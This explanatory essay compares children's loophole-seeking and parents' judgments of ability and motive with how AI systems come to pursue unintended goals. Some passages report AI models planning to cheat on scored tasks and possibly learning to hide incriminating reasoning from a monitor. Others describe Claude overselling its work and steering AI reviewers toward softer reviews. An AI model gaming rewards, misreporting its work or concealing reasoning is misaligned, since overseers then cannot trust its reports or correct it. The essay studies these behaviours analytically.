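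This openness may not last if developers train against it. To stop cheating, they could have a second AI read the model's reasoning and lower the score whenever it finds a plan to cheat. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the second AI can't detect, and that the model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. It suggests using such detections to fix the loophole in the scoring code, without penalising the model. This gives the reasoning a better chance of remaining useful as evidence.

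## Children who fall short of what parents expect

When a child doesn't do what a parent asked, the parent has to judge whether the child was unable to do it, misunderstood or didn't want to. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman once told his five-year-old son, who was watching videos on a phone, to put the phone down. The boy put it on the table and kept watching. "It's clear that he knew what I meant," Ullman told the website BOLD. A toddler who did the same thing might have thought his father wanted the phone on the table.

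Ullman went on to study such behaviour with Sophie Bridgers, Laura Schulz and other psychologists. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) sorts responses to a request by how they fit its meaning. Compliance fits what the parent intended, a loophole fits only some other possible reading, and non-compliance fits no reading. In one of the paper's stories, Bo is playing with Legos when his father says it's time to get in the tub. Bo can have a bath, climb into the empty tub and keep playing, or stay where he is.

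This sorting is based only on behaviour, so a boy who thought his father wanted him in a dry bathtub would fall into the same category as a boy who was dodging his bath. Only the second is using a loophole in the full sense. To tell the two apart, we need separate evidence of what the boy understood.

### What parents report

*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) reports a survey of 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents said that 60% of the children had used loopholes, with 45% still doing so and 15% having stopped. On average the behaviour began at five or six, was most frequent at seven or eight, and tapered off at nine or ten. Children who used loopholes typically did so once every few days to once every few weeks. When one parent said "You need to do some reading", the child read a single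 sentence. Another child was told to stop jumping on "that couch" and moved to the other couch.

The 60% figure probably understates how many children ever use loopholes, because the sample included three- and four-year-olds who may have started later. The age at which children stop using them is less certain, because it comes from the 62 children who had already stopped, while 191 were still using them. Leaving out children who continue into their teens makes the average stopping age look lower than it is.

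Parents also had to remember, sometimes years later, whether a child had been sly or confused. A few parents reported loopholes at age two, but Bridgers and colleagues think those children more likely misunderstood the request. Other parents in the survey may have made the same mistake, though it is harder to spot at later ages. A parent who assumes that small children are confused and seven-year-olds are sly will report loopholes starting somewhere in between, regardless of what the children were thinking.

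### What children themselves understand

Experiments with children are better evidence on this point. *Learning Loopholes* (Bridgers, Broski and colleagues, 2025) combined the parent survey with three studies of children aged four to ten, with 723 participants altogether (733 in an earlier preprint). The researchers told children stories like Bo's and asked how much trouble the child in the story would get into. They also asked when other children would be likely to use a loophole, and had children invent loopholes.

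According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, four-year-olds expected a loophole to bring as much trouble as ignoring the parent completely, while children from five to eight expected it to bring less. Children got better at inventing loopholes between five and seven, and by eight they could do it reliably on demand. They also predicted that other children would use loopholes more when the child and the parent wanted different things.

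Some of the older children in a 2021 pilot study explained the idea quite precisely. One said that a girl who had cleared her floor by piling everything on the bed was doing what her mother said, "but not exactly what her mom meant". A nine-year-old thought that a boy who had to stop playing on his Xbox and picked up a PlayStation instead would get into no trouble if he had been confused, but a little if he knew what he was doing. The boy's parents would have to work out which it was, and the child saw that they couldn't do so from his behaviour alone.

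Adults had similar expectations. Bridgers and colleagues asked 55 adults to rate children's responses on a scale from 0 to 3. The adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than refusal, and they expected parents to find it funnier than either refusal or compliance. All of these ratings are predictions, and nobody in these studies observed whether real parents go easier on loopholes.

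### Why understanding makes a loophole possible

To use a loophole, a child has to understand what the parent meant, want something that conflicts with it, expect open refusal to have bad consequences, and find another reading that the words allow. Bridgers and colleagues propose that the listener first works out what the speaker wants and, if complying looks bad for him, searches for other possible readings, which he now ranks partly by how useful each would be.

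Suppose a boy values watching more videos at 5, the trouble he would get into for openly refusing at −6, and the trouble for using a loophole at −3. Obeying is worth 0, refusing is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and the loophole is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so he puts the phone on the table and keeps watching. If his father stops finding this funny and the loophole gets him into as much trouble as refusing, it is also worth −1, and the boy will turn the phone off.

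A boy who doesn't know what his father meant can't make this calculation. He may still do something his father didn't want, but he won't have chosen it because it suits him better than what his father meant. His mistakes should also sometimes go against his own interests. He might take "no more videos on the phone" as a ban on the television as well.

People who exploit a loophole fail to do what someone wanted partly because they understood what that person wanted. Children use loopholes more over the same years in which they get better at understanding other people. We would expect the opposite if missing the point were always due to a lack of intelligence. Laura Wagner, a developmental psychologist who wasn't involved in the research, made a related comparison to lying. She told Scientific American that children under three or four are bad liars because they are bad at working out what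 other people know.

Bridgers and colleagues suspect that the later decline occurs because the excuse becomes less effective. The decline doesn't suggest that children lose the skill. A parent may accept that a five-year-old was confused about the phone, but is unlikely to believe the same of a twelve-year-old, and by then the joke is no longer new.

### When the excuse stops working

If people use loopholes to get into less trouble, their appeal should depend on how seriously others take the request. *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) tested this with stories about adults. In a neutral story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he bounces his basketball in the living room. In a moral one, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch and a friend tells him to put it back, so he puts it back and takes a different package.

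The researchers asked 360 adults to rate the trouble on a scale from 0 to 10. In the neutral stories, people expected a loophole to bring 1.14 points less trouble than refusal. In the moral stories the difference was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the loopholes were no longer funny.

In a second experiment, 150 adults saw the loophole and the refusal side by side and chose which would cause more trouble. The reported statistics imply that they chose the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and 32% of the time in moral ones. Moral stakes eliminated the loophole's advantage over refusal when people judged each act separately, but only reduced it when they compared the two directly.

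Parece and colleagues admit they can't explain the effect. They reject one explanation, that nobody could honestly misunderstand a moral request, partly because Omar could hardly claim to have misunderstood either. Harm may be a better explanation, since the neighbour loses a package however cleverly Finn interprets his friend's words. The stories were all about adults, so the study doesn't show that parents judge children the same way.

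### Parents who expect too much

Ullman would have been wrong to think his son needed a clearer explanation of "put the phone down". Parents also make the opposite mistake, treating a child as unwilling when the child isn't yet able. *Tuning In* (2016), a report by the American early-childhood organisation Zero to Three, describes an October 2015 survey that asked 2,200 parents of children up to age five when children become able to do various things.

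| Ability | Approximate age children have it | Parents who expected it before age three |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing and taking turns | 3 to 4 years | 71% |
| Resisting something parents have forbidden | 3.5 to 4 years | 56% |
| Controlling emotions, such as not having a tantrum when frustrated | 3.5 to 4 years | 42% |

Thirty-six percent of the parents thought that children could resist a forbidden temptation before age two. Jacobson (2000), in *Early Childhood*, reported similar results from an earlier survey, in which over half of the parents of very young children expected a 15-month-old to share toys.

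Zero to Three found that many parents expect too much of a toddler's self-control but too little of her understanding. Children become aware that other people have different thoughts and feelings at about 18 months, but 49% of parents thought this happened at three years or later. A parent with both beliefs would tend to miss how much a two-year-old notices and then blame her for not stopping herself.

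Zero to Three warns that parents who overestimate a child's self-control may punish the child when she needs support. This is plausible, but the survey measured what parents believed and didn't compare how parents with different beliefs treated their children.

Parents can more easily mistake inability for unwillingness when a toddler talks well. PBS's *Toddlers and Self-Control* points out that a child who can recite "Hands are not for hitting" may still be unable to follow the rule, because the part of the brain that restrains impulses isn't well developed before age three. Asking her to state the rule would therefore test only whether she knows it.

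Self-control is hard to classify as either ability or motivation. A two-year-old can keep her hands still, and often does, so in one sense she is able to stop hitting. But she may know the rule, want to please her mother and still hit her brother because the urge is stronger. She resembles the language models that worked out the best choice in a betting game and then made another. The practical question for a parent is whether a stronger reason to behave would help, since harsher punishment won't give the child self-control she hasn't yet developed.

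### Offering a reward

Schools have a simple way to test whether a stronger incentive would help a struggling student. In *Can't Do/Won't Do Assessment*, a form for choosing how to help, the assessor offers the student an incentive to beat an earlier score on a similar test. A rise of at least 15% suggests that the problem is motivation, and a smaller rise suggests that it is skill. If the score rises by at least 15% but is still below a set cut-off, the student needs help with both.

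Suppose a girl solves 20 arithmetic problems in a few minutes, below the cut-off of 25, and then tries again for a prize. If she solves 26, a rise of 30%, she evidently had the skill already. If she solves 21, a rise of 5%, she probably needs teaching. If she solves 24, a rise of 20%, she could have tried harder the first time, but she is still below the cut-off.

*Using Brief Assessments to Select Math Fluency and On-task Behavior Interventions* describes 2004 research by Duhon and colleagues on the same kind of test. Students who do well when offered an incentive would probably benefit from rewards for improvement, while those who don't would probably benefit from instruction. Teachers can learn to make this distinction themselves. In *Training Teachers to Differentiate Instruction to Address Work Completion Problems in Math*, Kane (2020) trained three middle school teachers to decide which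 problem a student had and choose suitable strategies.

A large improvement is more informative than a lack of one. A girl who goes on to solve 26 problems must have been able to solve them. A rise near the 15% threshold is only three extra problems for her, so it could come from practice or luck. If her score doesn't improve, she may lack the skill, she may not care about the prize, or the prize may make her so nervous that she does worse.

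The assessment also leaves out misunderstanding. Suppose a boy adds the numbers on a page of subtraction problems because he hasn't noticed the minus signs. A prize will make him add faster, but his score will stay at zero, and anyone going by the form will probably think he lacks the skill, when he needs someone to point out the minus signs. A sensible assessor would look at his answers as well as his score.

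A reward can still reveal misunderstanding when it's unclear how a child interpreted a request. Suppose Ullman had offered his son an ice cream for putting the phone down. A boy who knew what his father meant would have a reason to turn off the video, while one who had misunderstood would put the phone on the table, keep watching and expect his ice cream.

### Diagnosing an AI system in the same way

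Like a child who uses a loophole, an AI system may understand what we want and still not do it. As with children, changing the incentives can help show whether the system lacked ability or motivation, but this is harder to do with AI. An assessor can usually find out what prize a child would like. A prize promised to a language model is only more text in the prompt, and its effect depends on how the model was trained to respond to such text. If the promise improves the model's work, the model had the ability. If it doesn't, that is even weaker evidence of inability than it would be for a child, because the promise may have given the model no more reason to try. Developers can create a stronger incentive by training the model on a new score, but this risks teaching it the skill they wanted to test for.

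A larger reward for a high score also makes cheating more attractive to both children and models. The assessor can sit beside the girl and check that she does the arithmetic herself. Tests that a coding assistant can't edit serve the same purpose.

Better wording may not be enough either. Ullman suggests that parents add "and no funny business!" to a request. The child learns little from this about what the parent wants, because he mostly knew already. It mainly takes away his excuse, which helps if he minds getting into trouble. METR's instructions not to cheat did little to change o3's plans, and we don't know of anything o3 minds the way a child minds annoying his father.

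We have plenty of evidence besides the phone incident about what Ullman's son wanted. Children ask for videos, complain when the videos stop and try to avoid being told off, and parents can also draw on having been children themselves. But when an AI system does something unwanted, people often infer its goal from the same behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. Bridgers and colleagues were wary of this in 2021, when they wrote that machines didn't wilfully misunderstand goals any more than a collapsing bridge is lazy. Murthy and colleagues likewise objected to calling it a loophole when a program reaches a high score in an unintended way, because the designer, not the program, notices the difference between the score and the intention. Their objection fits the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun. It fits less well for some current models, which can write out the intended reading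 and their reason for choosing another.

Children's abilities also develop in a familiar order, which helps parents judge what a child can do. A parent whose ten-year-old can explain a joke about loopholes can assume the child understands "put the phone down". People can't make the same inference about AI systems, since a model can do difficult mathematics and still miscount the letters in a word. In Murthy and colleagues' experiments, some models from the time of GPT-3 rated loopholes much as children do but were poor at inventing them. Children, too, can judge loopholes some years before they reliably produce them. But those models are long obsolete, and two abilities that happen to come in the same order are a poor basis for predicting the rest.

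AI systems are easier to diagnose than children in one respect. The parents in the survey had to rely on their memory of what a child did years ago, and nobody can repeat a request to a child as if it were the first time. Researchers can keep a complete record of what a model did, return to the moment before it acted, change one sentence of the request and run the model again.

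## Upbringing and evolution as models for how motives are formed

An answer on the website AISafety.info, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?*, uses contraception to explain how a machine could know our real intentions and ignore them. People know that sex can lead to children, and biologists can explain why natural selection favoured ancestors who wanted sex, yet couples still use contraception. Natural selection left people with an urge to have sex but not with an urge to fulfil its evolutionary function, so learning about evolution gives them no reason to behave differently.

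*Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures that care only about genetic fitness, or how many copies of their genes they leave behind. They would have sex only to conceive. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their fitness. Grandmothers would babysit until they took more from the family than they gave, and then kill themselves. Hardly anyone lives like this, so people are a real example of intelligent beings who understand the process that made them without adopting its "aim".

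Some people reject contraception because they believe that reproduction is the natural purpose of sex. They generally think that God gave sex this purpose, and they already want to do what God intended, so knowing the purpose affects their behaviour. Knowing what its designers meant would similarly affect an AI that already wanted to do it.

### What natural selection couldn't do

Evolution has no intentions, as a footnote to the AISafety.info answer notes. The footnote compares evolution to stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's connections during training, and adds that researchers disagree about how relevant the comparison is. Reproductive success plays roughly the role of a scoring rule, and human urges play the role of learned goals, but nothing corresponds to a designer's intended goal. Contraception can therefore illustrate a learned goal that departs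 from the score, but not a creature that disregards its designer's wishes.

Some critics go further and say that nothing went wrong in the human case, since without a trainer there was no goal for people to miss. This is too strong, because the agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need would have behaved the same way if its reward had come about by accident.

Carlsmith's point about concepts is a stronger objection to the comparison with evolution. Developers can reward honesty in a model that already has the concept, but natural selection couldn't do the same with genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. It could only favour urges that tended to go with having descendants, such as a liking for sex and sweet food.

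Developers can also correct a mistake much faster than evolution can. The contraceptive pill came into use around 1960, fewer than three human generations ago. If people who strongly want children have more of them and pass on some of that desire, the gap between sex and reproduction might narrow over hundreds of generations. A developer who notices an unwanted habit in a model can start retraining it the same week.

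*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) points out that natural selection never edits what an animal has learned, whereas AI training directly adjusts the network that acts. Animals learn throughout their lives, in billions of small steps, and lose what they have learned when they die. Natural selection then slightly changes the balance of inherited traits in the next generation. The paper is about sudden jumps in capability (the "sharp left turn"), but the difference matters for motives too. It makes AI training look more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, and a person's lifetime of rewards predicts what they like rather better than their ancestors' reproductive success does. A person who uses contraception, for example, grew up in a world that had it and acquired their habits there.

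In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison, a character called Simplicia makes the practical version of this case. She complains that her opponent won't allow "We train for X and get X" as a step in any plan, although engineers train systems for very specific tasks all the time. She is right about most tasks, but the coin-collecting agent also seemed to have learned what its trainers wanted until they moved the coin. Contraception changed people's circumstances in much the same way. Past success in training is most reassuring when the new situation resembles the old ones.

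### Whether people count as a failure

The comparison also assumes that humans turned out badly by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes this because human intelligence enormously increased the number of human genes in the world. The essay also argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we should find, for example, evidence of clever dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by ancestors of the elephant.

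The missing ruins are weak evidence, because perhaps no dinosaur became clever enough to build a city that could collapse. The population figures and the fact that many people want children are harder to dismiss. *A lot of people want kids*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that very few people try to have as many as they can. Sperm banks have to pay donors rather than charge them. People compete much harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate, most tyrants didn't use their power to father thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

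Both sides can be right because they are asking about different things. Human urges only roughly matched reproduction, but they still produced billions of people while there were few ways to satisfy them without having children. What people do with more options is a better guide to what they want, and so far they have mostly used those options to have fewer children. This later behavior matters more to someone worried about AI, because a system may serve its designers well for years before it has any alternative.

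A separate argument uses evolution to predict what motives an AI will have. *The Selfish Machine* considers why a superior intelligence might want to dominate us, and notes that an intelligent alien species would probably have evolved through natural selection, which is ruthlessly competitive. This reason to fear aliens applies to AI only if AI systems compete in a similar way, with the ones that best preserve and copy themselves becoming more common. Biologists and AI researchers recently warned about such "evolvable AI" in a scientific journal. Boudry rejects the warning in *What Does AI Want?*, whose subtitle answers "nothing much". Competition between AI companies isn't enough to show that AI systems compete in this way, because customers choose between models as breeders choose between dogs, and breeders have mostly selected for dogs that get on with people. Software that copied itself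 without anyone's permission would be closer to the alien case.

### Levers without machinery

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky attacked the old idea of raising an AI like a child. The name comes from a television story he had heard about, in which aliens can make their ships pass through asteroids. A captain pries the lever that controls this power off a captured alien ship and takes it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it operated would still be on the alien ship.

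Yudkowsky thinks kindly but occasionally strict parents are a lever of this kind. They have a good effect on a child because of machinery the child was born with, including a tendency to return kindness for kindness. People overlook the machinery because every child has it. Upbringing varies from family to family, so it seems to explain the whole effect.

In support, he points out that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that an animal with a permanent thick coat needs, plus some way to detect cold and trigger hair growth. Someone who sees only the cold and then the coat may think that the cold alone produced it. Culture also depends on what the learner is born with, he argues, since sending a lizard to college would not educate it. Children also do more than copy what is around them. When they grow up hearing a jumble of several languages with no consistent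 grammar, they end up speaking a new language that has one.

The same loving treatment may therefore have no effect on a different kind of mind. A machine that only maximises paperclips will still do so after a loving upbringing. One reader of the essay compared raising an AI in a family to having a forklift lift weights to make it stronger.

Yudkowsky also claims that programmers would find it easier to make an AI nice unconditionally than to make one that becomes nice if people treat it well. Another reader objected that a general ability to learn from other people might be simpler to build than a particular set of values, just as a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902 but not 6 by 13. That is a fair objection about complexity, but it doesn't make the upbringing plan work, because a machine that absorbed whatever surrounded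 it would absorb people's cruelty and carelessness too.

In a comment under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that treating an AI like a human child wouldn't be enough, but asked whether everyone could also agree that a "grown" AI would depend on the environment in which it was "raised". Yudkowsky agreed, with the qualification that it would depend on how the programmers had made the young AI depend on its environment. Today's systems plainly do depend on the environment in which they are "raised", as the goblin habit illustrates. Yudkowsky's qualification still matters, because the habit spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI had rewarded it.

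### Caregivers, users and developers

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks AI researchers have something to learn from parents, grandparents and preschool teachers. She writes that people have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned, but also give children a protected place to experiment and work out new goals for new circumstances. She contrasts caregiving with a bargain, in which each side gives something up to get something back. A father looking after a baby has instead made the baby's interests part of his own.

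Gopnik's proposal differs in aim from most work on alignment. She expects greater intelligence to bring greater independence, and she doesn't want robots that suppress their own goals to please us. By her standard, a good upbringing produces someone who can reject some of the parents' values, but a designer who wants a coding assistant to leave the tests alone doesn't want it to reject the designer's values. Gopnik wrote when GPT-3 was an impressive language model and described fully intelligent, autonomous robots as still far off, so her proposal was mainly for machines that didn't exist yet.

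She also mentions abilities that make human care work, such as understanding other minds and a natural aptitude for teaching, and says that both children and caregivers have them. These abilities are the machinery Yudkowsky had in mind. Hayes, in *Moral Education of AI*, similarly argues that good choices require more than a rulebook: they need a mind that can adopt another person's perspective and feel the weight of a value. If so, anyone planning to raise an AI first has to find out whether it has such a mind.

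The computer scientist De Kai, who built an early online translation system, wrote *Raising AI* for the general public. According to the review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, he argues that fear distorts our thinking about AI and that AI systems copy us as children copy their parents, which makes readers the parents. He urges them to like and share more varied posts, so that the algorithms behind their feeds learn better habits, and to organise as parents do at a school.

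The reviewer likes De Kai's comparison with parenthood but doesn't think an AI system's users are its parents. Children also copy classmates and neighbours, so being copied doesn't make someone a parent. A parent controls a child's early surroundings, shapes the child's values and takes responsibility for the result, and users can do none of this. In the reviewer's version, research scientists resemble evolution because they determine what kinds of mind are possible. The engineers who train a model are its early parents, and the companies that deploy it take over as parents later. Users are the neighbourhood, and regulators are the child protection service.

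Developers fit the role of parent better than users do. Someone who likes a wider range of posts mostly changes their own feed. Users' ratings can affect a later model, but only if a developer decides to train on them and chooses how much they count. Comparing developers to parents still doesn't show that models respond to training as children respond to care. A reader of the review complained that neither it nor the book, as the review described it, addressed the actual arguments that AI is dangerous, and the reviewer agreed that the review hadn't.

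### What parents know about children

One AI researcher takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Gopnik's, suggesting that parents succeed because they understand children's *inductive biases*, the tendencies to draw one lesson rather than another from experiences that fit both. The researcher contrasts ordinary parents with imaginary ones who try to make every childhood reward safe even for a genius who exploits it fully. Ordinary parents don't need to be so careful, and can bribe a toddler with a biscuit without expecting the child to become an adult motivated mainly by biscuits. They also know that timing matters, and that keeping a teenager away from heavy drug use may do a lot to shape the adult. On this view, developers need to know which rewards, at which stage of training, produce which motives in a network.

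A sceptic replied that parents hardly need to understand any of this. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, grows up in surroundings like the ones the parent knew, and usually ends up with similar values even if nobody tries to teach them. Children copy adults who take no notice of them, and always having plenty of food affects how people see the world. The sceptic guessed that if you paid parents to make their children love playing the piano, about 35% of the children would, compared with perhaps 3% otherwise. The figures are invented, but it is reasonable to think that deliberate effort clearly works and still fails with most children.

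A defender of the idea illustrated this knowledge with a boy who scowls as he agrees to clean his room. His father predicts that the boy will clean it today to get a snack, but will stop once nobody can reward or punish him. The father can predict this because he knows boys, even though he has never studied inductive biases. Developers lack this advantage. A language model rarely shows such reluctance, since training has rewarded it for being polite whatever else it has learned.

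The defender admitted that deliberate parenting probably isn't the main reason children share their parents' values, but added that developers control things parents can't, including what an AI finds rewarding. Developers do have this control, and in principle it makes their job easier, but it is less useful if they don't understand the effects of their choices. A parent who could choose all of a baby's genes without knowing what most of them did might well do worse than one who left them alone.

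Studies of twins and adopted children can partly separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, but they don't settle how much training shapes an AI's motives. In a 2011 exchange on Econlib, an economics website, a critic pointed out that most parents behave much alike, and that growing up among the Amish or in an Orthodox Jewish family probably makes a difference even after allowing for genes. The blogger replied that the studies measure the kinds of parenting common in rich countries and were never suited to testing anything more unusual. Training a language model is far more unusual than an Amish upbringing, and a language model also lacks the human brain that all the children in those studies had.

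### Whether human text supplies some of the machinery

In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that makes an AI resent people who treat it badly. Developers now train networks instead on an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people who return kindness, bear grudges, keep promises and bring up children.

There is a good case that pre-training supplies part of what was missing. A few thousand examples of polite, honest answers can turn a pre-trained model into a passable assistant, but the same examples would teach an untrained network almost nothing.

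A commenter on Redwood Research's post about Claude reported that the model misbehaved mostly when it seemed to have given up on a task, and that encouragement worked surprisingly well. It helped to describe each newly discovered problem as progress and each failed test as useful information, as a patient teacher might with a discouraged pupil. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, at least one way of treating people also works on a model.

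It would also mean that bad treatment could affect a model, since the model might pick up the pattern of the resentful teenager from novels without any programmer having put it there. That possibility has led people to ask how much stories about dangerous robots make models dangerous. The newsletter *AI #168* calls it deeply stupid to blame the people who discuss the danger, but it also lists several academic papers on how pre-training text affects a model's values. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay recently proposed experiments with parenting practices during pre-training, such as giving a model children's books before anything morally complicated, but hadn't tried them.

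The case against this begins with the fact that text records what people did, not what made them do it. A historian can predict what a jealous king will do next without being jealous. A model that predicts kind characters well can also predict cruel ones, and which of them it resembles as an assistant depends on later training. That training can conflict with what the model learned from text. Another commenter on Redwood Research's post observed that Claude describes itself as valuing honesty highly but has habits that continually violate that value. Human writing may have given Claude the concept of honesty and the flattering self-description, while the scores given in later training may have had more influence on how it reported its work.

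Encouragement in a conversation also has less lasting effects than an upbringing. Years of patient teaching change a child, but only training changes a network, so encouraging words in a prompt have no effect on the model the next user gets. To find out whether models respond to upbringing in the fuller sense, researchers could train two copies of a pre-trained model on the same tasks with the same scores, adding a patient explanation to every correction for one copy and a curt "wrong" for the other. If the first copy later behaved more honestly than the second on tasks unlike any in its training, the comparison with children would be much stronger.

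### Asking what produces the human result

In the comparisons that survive these objections, we can identify what produces the result in people or in evolution, and the same cause is present in AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* sets out Pope's version of this requirement. He thinks human capabilities jumped because culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned, and that AI developers already keep what earlier models learned, in the relevant sense. If he is right about the mechanism and it doesn't apply to AI, there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting a similar jump, even as an illustration.

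Comparisons between human and AI motives can also be tested by identifying the mechanism behind the human result and checking whether the AI has it. People use contraception because evolution selected for urges that were only correlated with reproduction, and training can certainly reward something that is only correlated with what the designers want. Loving parents shape their children's motives through an inherited tendency to respond to love, and whether models have learned a substitute is an open question. Where nobody knows the mechanism, the comparison is at best a suggestion for an experiment.

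According to Redwood Research's post, a human colleague who constantly oversold their work as Claude did would seem "pathologically dishonest", but traits that go together in people needn't go together in AIs. They go together in people because the same conscience and fear of being caught restrain someone both when they write a progress report and when they fill in an expense claim. If neither stops them from overselling their work in the report, we expect them to be dishonest in the expense claim too.

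Claude doesn't fit this pattern very well. It generally admits to a problem when a user asks directly, which is when we'd expect an unscrupulous colleague to lie, and the author hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, obviously deliberate lie. But its overselling extends beyond final reports. When the models set up other AIs to review their work, they sometimes give instructions that lead to a much less critical review. The author tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to downplay problems. So a manager who caught Claude overselling one project would have good reason to check its other projects, but much less reason to assume it would lie about everything.

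Overselling in large organisations is a better human comparison, because its mechanism is also present in training. One commenter remarked that it is common there because the people who decide on promotions often can't tell who is competent from who merely seems so. Training has the same weakness when the scorer can't check the work. Overselling should therefore be worst on work that is hard to check, which is where Redwood Research's author mostly found it.

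Another commenter objected to the word "pathologically", arguing that a manager who sees a hundred new programmers each make the same beginner's mistake doesn't conclude that young people are pathological. Claude's conversations do resemble the hundred beginners in that each usually starts without any memory of the others. But the beginners are different people, and most learn from the mistake, while the same network runs all of Claude's conversations and doesn't learn from any of them by itself. If it oversells one job in ten, it will probably oversell about a hundred of the next thousand similar jobs, unless its developers retrain it or its users change how they ask.
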